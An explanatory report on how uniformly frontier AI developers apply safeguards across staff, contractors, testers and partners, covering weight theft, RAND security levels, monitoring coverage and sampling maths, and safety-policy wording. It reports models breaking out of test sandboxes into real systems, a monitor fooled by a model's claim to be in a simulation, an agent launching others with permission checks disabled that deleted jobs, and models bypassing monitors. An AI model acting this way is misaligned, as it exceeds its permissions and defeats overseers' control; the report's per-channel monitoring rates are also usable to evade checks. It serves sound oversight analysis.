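# How uniformly frontier AI developers apply security safeguards across teams, contractors and cloud partners

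## What uniform protection means in a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They keep internal security rules, and many also publish a safety framework, which is a policy that sets out the severe risks their models could pose and the safeguards the company will apply. A safeguard here is any measure that protects a model from theft or limits what people can do with access to it.

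Protection is uniform if a developer's safeguards hold everywhere its models are handled, including places the security team rarely sees. The people who write the rules do only a small part of the work the rules cover. Researchers copy models to run experiments. Contractors, many of whom work for outside firms, rate the models' answers. Government institutes test models before release, and cloud companies own many of the machines on which all of this runs. Outsiders can read a developer's policy, but they cannot tell from the policy alone where the safeguards are applied.

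### What there is to protect, and from whom

Training a model produces a large file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. RAND (2024), a US research institute's report on weight theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, at the time of the report, could have run a stolen model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words), without the developer monitoring its use. Leaks are also permanent, and RAND had already counted at least one, arguably two, involving one of the most capable models of its day.

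An unreleased model can be a more tempting target than a released one, since it may be stronger and its safeguards may be unfinished. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and gives this as one reason for the company-wide security drive it began in April 2026.

Research secrets are harder to locate than weights, which sit in files that a company can lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. An insight may be in code, a slide deck and several people's heads at once, and some can be explained in a short conversation. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training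 method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

User data, meaning the conversations and files that customers send to a model, is the most ordinary item on the list, since any software company holds something like it. It belongs here because the same internal accounts can matter for protecting both user data and model weights. Anthropic says its security drive cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

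The people who might want these things range from hobbyist hackers to the intelligence services of major states. Some are insiders, though RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to well-meaning staff who make mistakes. Other adversaries use legitimate accounts to ask the model for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Since 2026 Anthropic has also included its own models among the threats it considers, because a capable model might break out of the company's systems, or someone might get hold of it and use it to attack them.

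### Safeguards against theft and safeguards against misuse

Developers treat model theft and misuse as separate problems with separate safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven include measures to secure model weights, and all twelve include measures to prevent misuse of deployed models.

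The basic tool against theft is access control, which means the developer gives each person and program only the access they need and logs how they use it. The developer can also require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. In RAND's scheme for protection against criminals and insiders, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must consent before anyone makes a full copy of the weights.

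Limits on outgoing data make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. RAND suggests that researchers could run any code on a server that holds the weights, so long as the server returns only a small amount of output, perhaps one gigabyte per person per month, to no more than about fifty accounts. Many frontier models take up a terabyte or more. If all fifty people conspired and used their whole allowance for theft, they would need twenty months to take one terabyte. RAND advises wide margins, because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful to a thief. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection with no limit, a terabyte would take a little over two hours, so one forgotten connection could defeat the limits on all the others.

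The main automatic tool against misuse is the classifier, a smaller model that scans the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks or flags prohibited content. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time on its generally released models to stop, for example, requests for malware. Monitoring looks for patterns that a single exchange would not reveal. RAND recommends adding up suspicious behaviour across each user's sessions and across all users, so that an attacker cannot hide by splitting the work among many accounts. Developers also vet users, checking who they are before giving them access to a stronger or less restricted model.

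Theft safeguards surround the stored file and the network, while misuse safeguards sit on the path between a user and the running model, so the two can fail in different places. A person who reaches the model by some other path meets no classifier, however well the company guards the weights. This happened on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. RAND warns against this arrangement and advises that sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that escapes the usual monitoring. Theft is worse in one respect, since a thief with the weights can run the model without any of the developer's classifiers or monitoring.

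### The chain of delegation

A delegate is any team, contractor, tester or company that must apply safeguards on the developer's behalf. Delegation is unavoidable because a security team is too small to supervise everyone else directly. Even RAND's fairly demanding middle level of security calls for a security team of two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger. At a company of 2,000, that is 100 people.

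The security team holds the encryption keys and can grant accounts and read logs. Research teams handle the weights, the unreleased models and most of the research secrets, and they have the best reasons to want a restriction lifted. RAND points out that many existing research workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside, require full access to the weights. It adds that such work can leave behind local copies the security team does not know about and training-run files that people meant to delete.

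Data contractors write example answers and rate a model's answers, and developers use the results for further training. They normally work in a vendor environment, a set of systems separate from the developer's own, where they interact with the running model, sometimes before its release. The misuse safeguards matter most for them. They may also learn research secrets, since a rating task can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue more generally that the risk of a leak grows with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight.

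Outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models for dangerous abilities. They often need reduced-safeguard access, meaning a model with some of its misuse protections switched off, so they receive a less restricted version than ordinary customers do. They may also run it in their own test environments, which the developer may not control. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2026 security drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

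Cloud and data-centre companies house the machines that store and process the weights, and they control who can enter the building. In some commercial arrangements, a customer or partner runs the model on its own premises, so the weights leave the developer altogether. Software suppliers may never handle the weights, but their code runs inside the developer's systems with whatever permissions the developer gives it. Attackers can also get in through a supplier's own suppliers. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that handles logins for other businesses. The attackers entered through one of Okta's vendors and could then reach 366 companies, which may not have known the vendor existed.

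### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for comparing how well systems are protected. Each level corresponds to the attackers it should be able to stop. RAND drew up the levels after interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
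| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two-person approval, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
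| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Completely isolated storage for weights, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 must also have everything in SL1 and SL2. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for data centres that would meet SL5.

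RAND defines its security levels for a system, so a developer that claims a level for the whole company is claiming much more. RAND names five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs. An attacker can choose among them. If the main store of weights meets SL3 and a researcher's forgotten copy meets only SL1, the copy may keep out amateurs, but a professional hacker of the kind SL2 is meant to stop could well steal it. The money spent on securing the main store would not prevent that. RAND says explicitly that strength against one type of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

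The benchmarks also cover suppliers. At SL2, the developer must review its suppliers' security and either prevent or track down non-compliant copies of the weights. At SL3, any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the developer's own security. A developer therefore cannot meet SL3 if a supplier that could reach such material is still at SL1.

Claims to meet a RAND security level (SL) need careful reading for two reasons. First, RAND presents its lists as a guide for security teams and states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Two companies could therefore both claim SL4 and mean different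 things. Second, the levels concern the theft of model weights. RAND deliberately left out the misuse of legitimate access, so even a sound claim to SL4 would not show whether the developer's classifiers run on contractors' conversations.

### Coverage, exceptions and gaps

Coverage is the share of activity a safeguard runs on, out of all the activity it is meant to protect. An exception is a departure from policy that has been approved, recorded and offset with another measure. A gap is a departure that nobody approved, often because nobody knew about it.

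Suppose a developer's policy requires a bioweapons classifier on every exchange with its newest model. The model handles a million exchanges a day: 900,000 from customers, 60,000 from data contractors and 40,000 from a research team. The classifier runs on all the customer traffic and nothing else, so coverage is 90 per cent. The research team's traffic is an exception because the head of security agreed in writing to let the team study how the model answers dangerous questions without the classifier. The agreement lasts one month and covers six named people, and someone reads the logs every day. The contractors' traffic is a gap because they reach the model through an old connection that the engineers overlooked when they installed the classifier. It would still be a gap if every contractor were entirely trustworthy.

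In practice, a manager may verbally approve an exception to a safeguard and never record it, or record it without replacing the safeguard. A year later, a reviewer would struggle to tell the unrecorded exception from a gap in protection.

The invented case also separates three questions that people often confuse. An adequacy review examines whether the policy is good enough, which here means whether the classifier would catch a serious attempt to get help with a weapon if it ran on every exchange. A compliance review examines whether people follow the policy, and here they do for most of the traffic. The third question, uniformity, is whether they follow it equally everywhere. They do not, since the overall figure of 90 per cent combines full coverage of customers with no coverage of contractors.

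A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. A developer that held every team and supplier strictly to SL1 would be uniform but easy to steal from. Anthropic's account of the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, describes two kinds of failure. Someone had left internet access open in an outside evaluation environment where it should have been closed, which is a failure to carry out the plan. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence where it needed several, which is a fault in the plan itself.

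### Why identical rules are not the aim

Uniform protection can involve different rules for different assets and people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for an organisation to protect its weights at level 4 and its research insights at level 2 if it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights. Their central principle for guarding insights is compartmentalisation, under which each person sees only what the job requires. Applying a company's strictest rule to everyone would slow much of its research, while applying its loosest would expose the weights. Even for the weights, some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

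An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write a working cyberattack learns little if a classifier blocks every attempt, so Anthropic gives such evaluators models with reduced safeguards. In return, it now asks them to run the tests in a sealed environment, without internet access by default, and to monitor the model in real time. It does not ask this of customers who use the safeguarded models, because those models pose less risk, and it has documented the difference.

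A better test of uniformity is whether someone with the authority to do so approved each departure from policy, recorded it and put a substitute measure in place. A developer could still pass this test while granting so many exceptions that its policy describes little of what it does. The substitute measure can also fail. In the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for a legitimate test and relied on the surrounding environment to contain the models. That environment turned out to have an open connection to the internet, so the exception left a gap in protection.

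## How coverage is measured and how gaps stay hidden

A coverage figure can be accurate and still tell the developer little about where an attacker would succeed.

### Coverage as an average

Overall coverage is an average across channels. A channel here is any route by which people or programs reach a model, such as the public service, a contractors' platform or a tester's environment. With m channels, the formula is

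C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

where C is overall coverage, w₁ is the share of all activity that passes through the first channel, c₁ is the share of that channel's activity on which the safeguard runs, and so on for the others. The w's add up to 1.

Suppose four channels carry 90, 6, 3 and 1 per cent of the activity, and the safeguard runs on everything in the first three and nothing in the last. Overall coverage is (0.90 × 1) + (0.06 × 1) + (0.03 × 1) + (0.01 × 0) = 0.99, or 99 per cent. But an attacker who knows about the unprotected channel will use it every time. The 99 per cent figure would be a good guide to an attacker's chance of meeting the safeguard only if attackers chose channels at random, in proportion to traffic. At a million exchanges a day, the unprotected channel carries 10,000, enough for an attacker to hide among.

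The average can also improve while the gap remains. If customer traffic in the largest channel doubles, the unprotected channel's share falls from 1 per cent to about half a per cent and overall coverage rises to about 99.5 per cent, even though that channel is still unprotected. Listing coverage by channel avoids this problem because the unprotected channel still appears as zero.

OpenAI monitors its staff's use of coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps. It says less than 0.1 per cent of this traffic goes unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. The unmonitored traffic is mainly in custom or local setups, and OpenAI says it is working to close the gap. Coverage is very high, but a person or model that wanted to avoid the monitor would have good reason to use a custom setup, so the location of the gap matters more than its size.

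### Many partners

Averages are also a poor guide to whether anything will go wrong at all. Suppose a developer shares access with n partners, and that attackers have a probability p of breaching any given partner in a year. The chance that one partner gets through the year safely is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach, P, is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

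If each of twenty partners has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that none has one is 0.99^20, or about 0.818. P, the chance of at least one breach, is therefore about 18 per cent, so the developer should expect a year with a breach about once every five or six years.

If one of the twenty partners has a risk of 10 per cent, P becomes 1 − (0.99¹⁹ × 0.90), or 26 per cent, although the average risk per partner rises only from 1 to 1.45 per cent. Bringing the weak partner up to the standard of the rest would return P to 18 per cent. Halving the risk at the other nineteen instead would reduce P by almost exactly the same amount, but would presumably cost far more.

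Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the breaches are independent, meaning that a breach at one partner does not change the chance of a breach at another. A shared supplier breaks that assumption. If the same twenty partners, each with a 1 per cent risk, also used a login service that attackers breached in one year out of a hundred, gaining access to every partner, the chance of at least one breach would rise only from 18 to 19 per cent. The chance of all twenty being breached in the same year, however, would rise from almost zero to about 1 per cent. If the partners' entire risk came from the login service, the chance of any breach would be only 1 per cent, but every breach would hit all twenty. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of any breach while badly understating the chance that many partners are breached at once.

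Partners can share a fault as well as a supplier. Anthropic's later analysis confirmed that all four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests took place in evaluations built by one outside partner. Treating them as unrelated accidents would misjudge both the risk and the remedy.

### What a sample can miss

No developer has enough staff to read everything its models produce, so reviewers often look at a sample. If they pick a fraction f of the records at random, and k of all the records are bad, the chance S that the sample contains at least one bad record is very nearly

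S = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic searched went wrong, or about one in 23,500. A random 1 per cent review would have covered about 1,400 transcripts and had a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six. A 10 per cent review, or about 14,000 transcripts, would have had a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.90⁶). To reach 95 per cent, a team would have needed to read about 55,000.

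A clean sample is weak evidence that the full set is clean. If the full set contained 298 bad runs, a 1 per cent review would still find none of them about one time in twenty. A 10 per cent review would miss 28 bad runs about as often.

These calculations overstate how often review succeeds, because they assume that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they open. If reviewers notice only half of the bad transcripts they open, the 10 per cent review succeeds 26 per cent of the time. Automated reviewers can miss far more. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the run that worried it most, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor, itself a model, to treat the actions as permitted. Once Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged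 about half of the actions.

Anthropic also samples its own staff's use of its models, at rates that differ greatly by channel. The security blog rud.is lists the rates in its post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The last column below applies the formula to six bad exchanges in each kind of traffic.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read | Chance that they read at least one of six bad exchanges |
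|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 82% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 26% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.12% at best |

rud.is places the security-test incidents in the channel sampled at 0.2 per cent. A long run gives the sampler more chances than the table suggests. If the sampler picks exchanges independently, it has an 86 per cent chance of picking at least one from a run of a thousand, although a single exchange out of a thousand may look entirely ordinary.

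A second stage discards the monitors' likely false alarms, leaving staff about 50 cases a week to read. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, also discards most of the true ones.

### Configuration checks and outcome checks

All six bad runs depended on the open internet connection, which Anthropic and its partner both believed was closed. Someone could have discovered that it was open before the first run by trying to load an outside web page from inside the test environment.

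That would have been a configuration check, which examines how a system is set up, such as whether a connection is closed, a classifier is on, or an access list is up to date. Reading transcripts is an outcome check, which examines what happened afterwards. An outcome check can miss an open connection because the model may solve its exercise without ever looking for the internet. The connection is still open in those runs, so a configuration check would find it. If the tests run in a hundred different environments and one has an open connection, a hundred quick checks would find it, while reading 14,000 transcripts may well turn up nothing.

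Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, but monitored some high-risk tests in real time. It now asks partners who test models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Repeating the check matters because it goes out of date as soon as someone changes the system.

Outcome checks are especially weak if they look only for harm. After the incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found misconfigured sandboxes (sealed test environments) that its models had made use of. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox, so a count of such compromises would have missed them.

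Configuration checks find only the faults somebody thought to look for. The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 began when its models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A check for open connections would probably have passed that environment, so OpenAI had to rely on someone noticing what the models did and acting on it. Casar (2026), a US congressman writing to Anthropic, cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw the models' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody escalated it. Developers therefore need both kinds of check, and should start with the configuration check because it takes less effort.

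### Systems missing from the list

Both kinds of check need a list of the places where models run. If a channel is not on the list, it has no w in the coverage formula and cannot lower C. A developer could protect every channel it knows of and calculate 100 per cent coverage in good faith while an unlisted channel remains unprotected.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omitted its human-feedback platforms from the places where risk could arise, although contractors had by then been using them for nine months without bioweapons classifiers. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off blocking on these platforms also turned off the recording of flagged traffic, so the ordinary review process had nothing to review. Anthropic has since revised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also now considers it more likely that similar gaps exist without its knowledge,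 which is the right inference given how long this one lasted.

Monitoring can also miss individual users. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, that agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

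Anthropic looked for security-test incidents in the 141,006 runs where it believed a model could have reached the internet, but an automated search had missed some runs that belonged on that list. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's independent review. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the number of bad runs to seven.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a model to read more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but it covers only activity recorded in transcripts that Anthropic could search.

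### Who looks and who publishes

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three quantities:

R = N × d × q

The number of reported incidents is R = N × d × q, where N is the number that happened, d is the share the developer detects, and q is the share of detected incidents it publishes. For example, one company might have ten incidents, detect eight and publish all eight, while a rival has forty, detects ten and publishes one. The first company reports eight times as many incidents as its rival, even though it had a quarter as many.

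Both d and q vary a great deal in practice. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and its earliest known incident had by then gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic could not count on the victims to raise the alarm either. When it first published its findings, it had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism is reasonable, but Anthropic received the letter only because it had searched its transcripts.

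In September 2026, OpenAI announced six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails, most of them unpublished. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the larger one comes from internal safety testing that invites such behaviour, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm. Even so, a company's choice of what to publish can change its total by orders of magnitude.

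thezvi gives Anthropic credit for publishing failures that it could have kept to itself, and came away slightly reassured, on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst. Outsiders have no way to test that assumption. Anthropic did withhold one incident completely from the August report, and a Claude model that it had asked to review the draft judged that incident to be among the most informative about how its models behave, The Next Web reports.

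Comparisons between countries are harder still. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, US developers have disclosed incidents although no general law requires them to report every one, while China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety-test results for 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found them for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for US developers. A short list of known incidents at a Chinese company is therefore poor evidence that its safeguards work.

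Incident counts would be easier to compare if developers also published how many records they searched and how. Casar asked Anthropic for much of this, including the period, models and types of evaluation behind the 141,006 runs, and whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

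## What the written policies ask of staff, contractors and partners

A reviewer can call a missing safeguard a gap only if a rule required it. For frontier AI developers, the published rule is the safety framework. Most frameworks set safeguards according to how dangerous a model is. They describe in some detail which abilities call for stronger protection, but give much less detail about who may be handling the model when that protection applies.

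### The groups that seven frameworks name

METR quotes the main security passages of the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the same twelve companies and also looks at who checks compliance. The table combines findings from both sources for seven developers. Anthropic's policy has since changed a great deal, so the table shows both version 2.2 (2025) and version 3.4 (2026) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. A framework may contain more than METR quotes, so "none named" describes only the quoted security passages.

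| Developer | Staff and internal research | Contractors, testers and hosts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection against insiders who cannot reach systems that process the weights | Supplier reviews; documentation for partners' environments; substitute controls for trusted users | Chief executive and a designated officer; yearly outside review of procedure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Plan to log and analyse all critical AI-development work | Officer reviews major contracts; contractors appear only in advice to the industry | Anthropic, through public Risk Reports; yearly outside review of procedure |
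| OpenAI | Access management | Supply-chain security | Internal advisory group; independent security audits for models of "High" capability |
| Google DeepMind | Safety review before large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research | None named | Internal governance body |
| Meta | Access for a core research team, or for a few experts at the highest risk level | None named | Company leadership |
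| Microsoft | Weights of the most capable models only for core research, safety and security teams | Outside firms may help to test security | Designated executives; internal audit |
| Amazon | Permission groups, hardware login tokens, company-managed devices | None named | Internal process |
| xAI | None named | None named | xAI reviews its own adherence |

None of the passages METR quotes from these seven companies mentions data contractors. Meta and Microsoft come closest to addressing theft by contractors, because they list the people who may have the weights and so exclude everyone else, but the list does not address misuse.

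xAI instead makes a claim about results. It states that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. Read literally, this covers every copy everywhere, since a theft from a supplier would prove it false. But it gives a reviewer nothing to inspect before the theft happens.

Amazon's policy is far more specific and therefore easier to check. All frontier development "that occurs in AWS accounts" (accounts on Amazon's own cloud service) must meet a required level of security, and researchers must encrypt even temporary local copies of model data. As worded, the security requirement does not cover development outside AWS accounts.

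Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research. However, it uses the levels to indicate goals and expects the specific measures to change substantially, so its SL3 recommendation does not clearly include RAND's SL3 rule about suppliers.

Under Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse, an internal body must approve a safety case before any external deployment of a model with dangerous abilities. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company extends this requirement to large internal deployments only for models that could accelerate AI research. A platform where an outside firm's staff rate an unreleased model might count as an external deployment, an internal one or neither.

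### Anthropic's clause on partners' environments

Anthropic's 2025 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, applied, for example, once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. It had a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. Both required Anthropic to document how all relevant models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. The change log records no change to this clause after version 2.0, from October 2024.

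None of the passages METR quotes from the other six developers is as direct about partners. Even so, the obligation was modest. Anthropic had to describe how a partner's environment would comply, but it did not have to visit or test that environment. The description formed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that it had met the standard. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. They then had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The partner would have obligations only under its contract, and the officer's duties included reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. How far the clause applied to cloud companies' own data centres was later disputed.

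The wording did not fit contractors well. Anthropic defined its deployment standards as measures for safe use by external users ("our users and customers") and internal users ("our employees"). Someone paid by an outside firm to rate a model's answers is neither a customer nor an employee. If that person works on a platform that Anthropic runs, the platform is also hard to call a partner's environment.

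This mattered in practice because the clause was in force for about nine months of the period in which the human-feedback platforms lacked bioweapons classifiers. That could be read as a breach, because the standard covered all relevant models, or not, because nobody had "deployed" the models on those platforms. Naming contractors in the policy would have settled the question and given someone a reason to check the platforms.

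The rule for outside testers and internal researchers was clearer. Anthropic could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if it set criteria for access and showed that other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting, access controls, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. This is a proper exception because it requires substitute controls. The policy did not specify how Anthropic would measure equivalence, which is the hard part because vetting and monitoring fail in quite different ways from a classifier.

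Anthropic's rules about suppliers were in a baseline standard, ASL-2. It required the company to review vendors' security regularly, keep copies of the weights only on approved systems, and give periodic security training to "all employees", a phrase that does not obviously include vendors' staff.

### Insiders who can reach the weights

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

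The definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders depend on access, with little regard to skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An engineer of ordinary ability who can request temporary access is therefore a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would stop that engineer from stealing the model.

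Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. The weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. It judged that the few employees able to steal the model would not change the risk significantly. For models that could automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft.

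This ranking of causes is plausible, but it is based on the number of possible thieves, and the size of the loss matters too. One employee who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model, which is the scenario Anthropic described. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, so a company that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3, despite the shared number.

The exclusion also makes the standard uneven. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, who cannot reach the weights, but set no requirement for stopping people who can reach them. It said it would keep improving those protections in preparation for higher levels, but the standard set no date or target.

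### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the whole structure on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This version drops the section on safeguards assessment, which had contained both clauses about partners' environments, and version 3.4 does not restore the clauses. The change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation, without mentioning that the clauses were removed.

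The old duty to apply protections in partners' environments may partly survive through Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, access controls for users exempt from the classifiers, and a number of security controls. But the promise concerns how strong the protections are, and a developer could keep a classifier just as strong while running it in fewer places. The officer still reviews major contracts.

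Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build costly safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and moved security at roughly RAND's SL4 level into the recommendations. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning. They prefer an honest account of the constraints to commitments a company will not keep, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But they think the SL4 change weakens future security.

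The collective action argument applies well to SL4, which is very expensive, but poorly to the clause about partners, because a developer that documents how its partners comply is at little disadvantage to a rival that does not. A better explanation for the clause's removal is Anthropic's view that fixed lists of controls are too rigid and that a developer should instead make a strong argument for safety. That approach lets Anthropic adapt, but it no longer requires anyone to write about partners each time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the new policy's central principle is trust, since Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes.

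Anthropic has replaced its old assessments with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place for every model it covers and any noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report. Publishing departures is an improvement on version 2.2, which promised only periodic information about noncompliance. However, the reports are organised by model, so Anthropic can cover every model and still leave out a place where one of them runs, as it did with the human-feedback platforms in the February 2026 report. Details about partners are also among the most likely to be redacted from the public version, since Anthropic lists contractual obligations to third parties as a reason for redaction.

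Insiders can see more than the public, but Anthropic has changed their access too. Since July 2026 it has had to show the full report to at least 200 employees. It previously showed the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says it compartmentalised the report because some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. As a result, fewer people can compare the full report with what they see in their own part of the company.

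An outside organisation must review a report only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and its redactions would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Those goals appear in a second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says they are public goals, not hard commitments. The goal most relevant to uniform protection is "eyes on everything", under which Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. Achieving this would close many of the monitoring gaps inside the company. The wording covers internal AI development, so it is unclear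 whether the goal would include a vendor environment or a tester's sandbox.

Another of Anthropic's goals was to build a method for finding jailbreaks in the chemical and biological weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The result is good evidence about how well the classifiers withstand attack, but it provides none about channels on which they do not run.

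The 2026 policy mentions contractors once, in its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic writes that developers whose models can automate AI research will probably need controls that stop "employees and contractors", including the chief executive, from evading an internal usage policy. This is the broadest statement about people in any version of the policy described here, but Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following it alone.

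### Reporting noncompliance

A developer that cannot inspect every channel depends on people who notice problems. Anthropic (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 it published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting those who report it, which it had released internally in February. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Informal questions matter because many security gaps look like ordinary technical arrangements to the people working with them.

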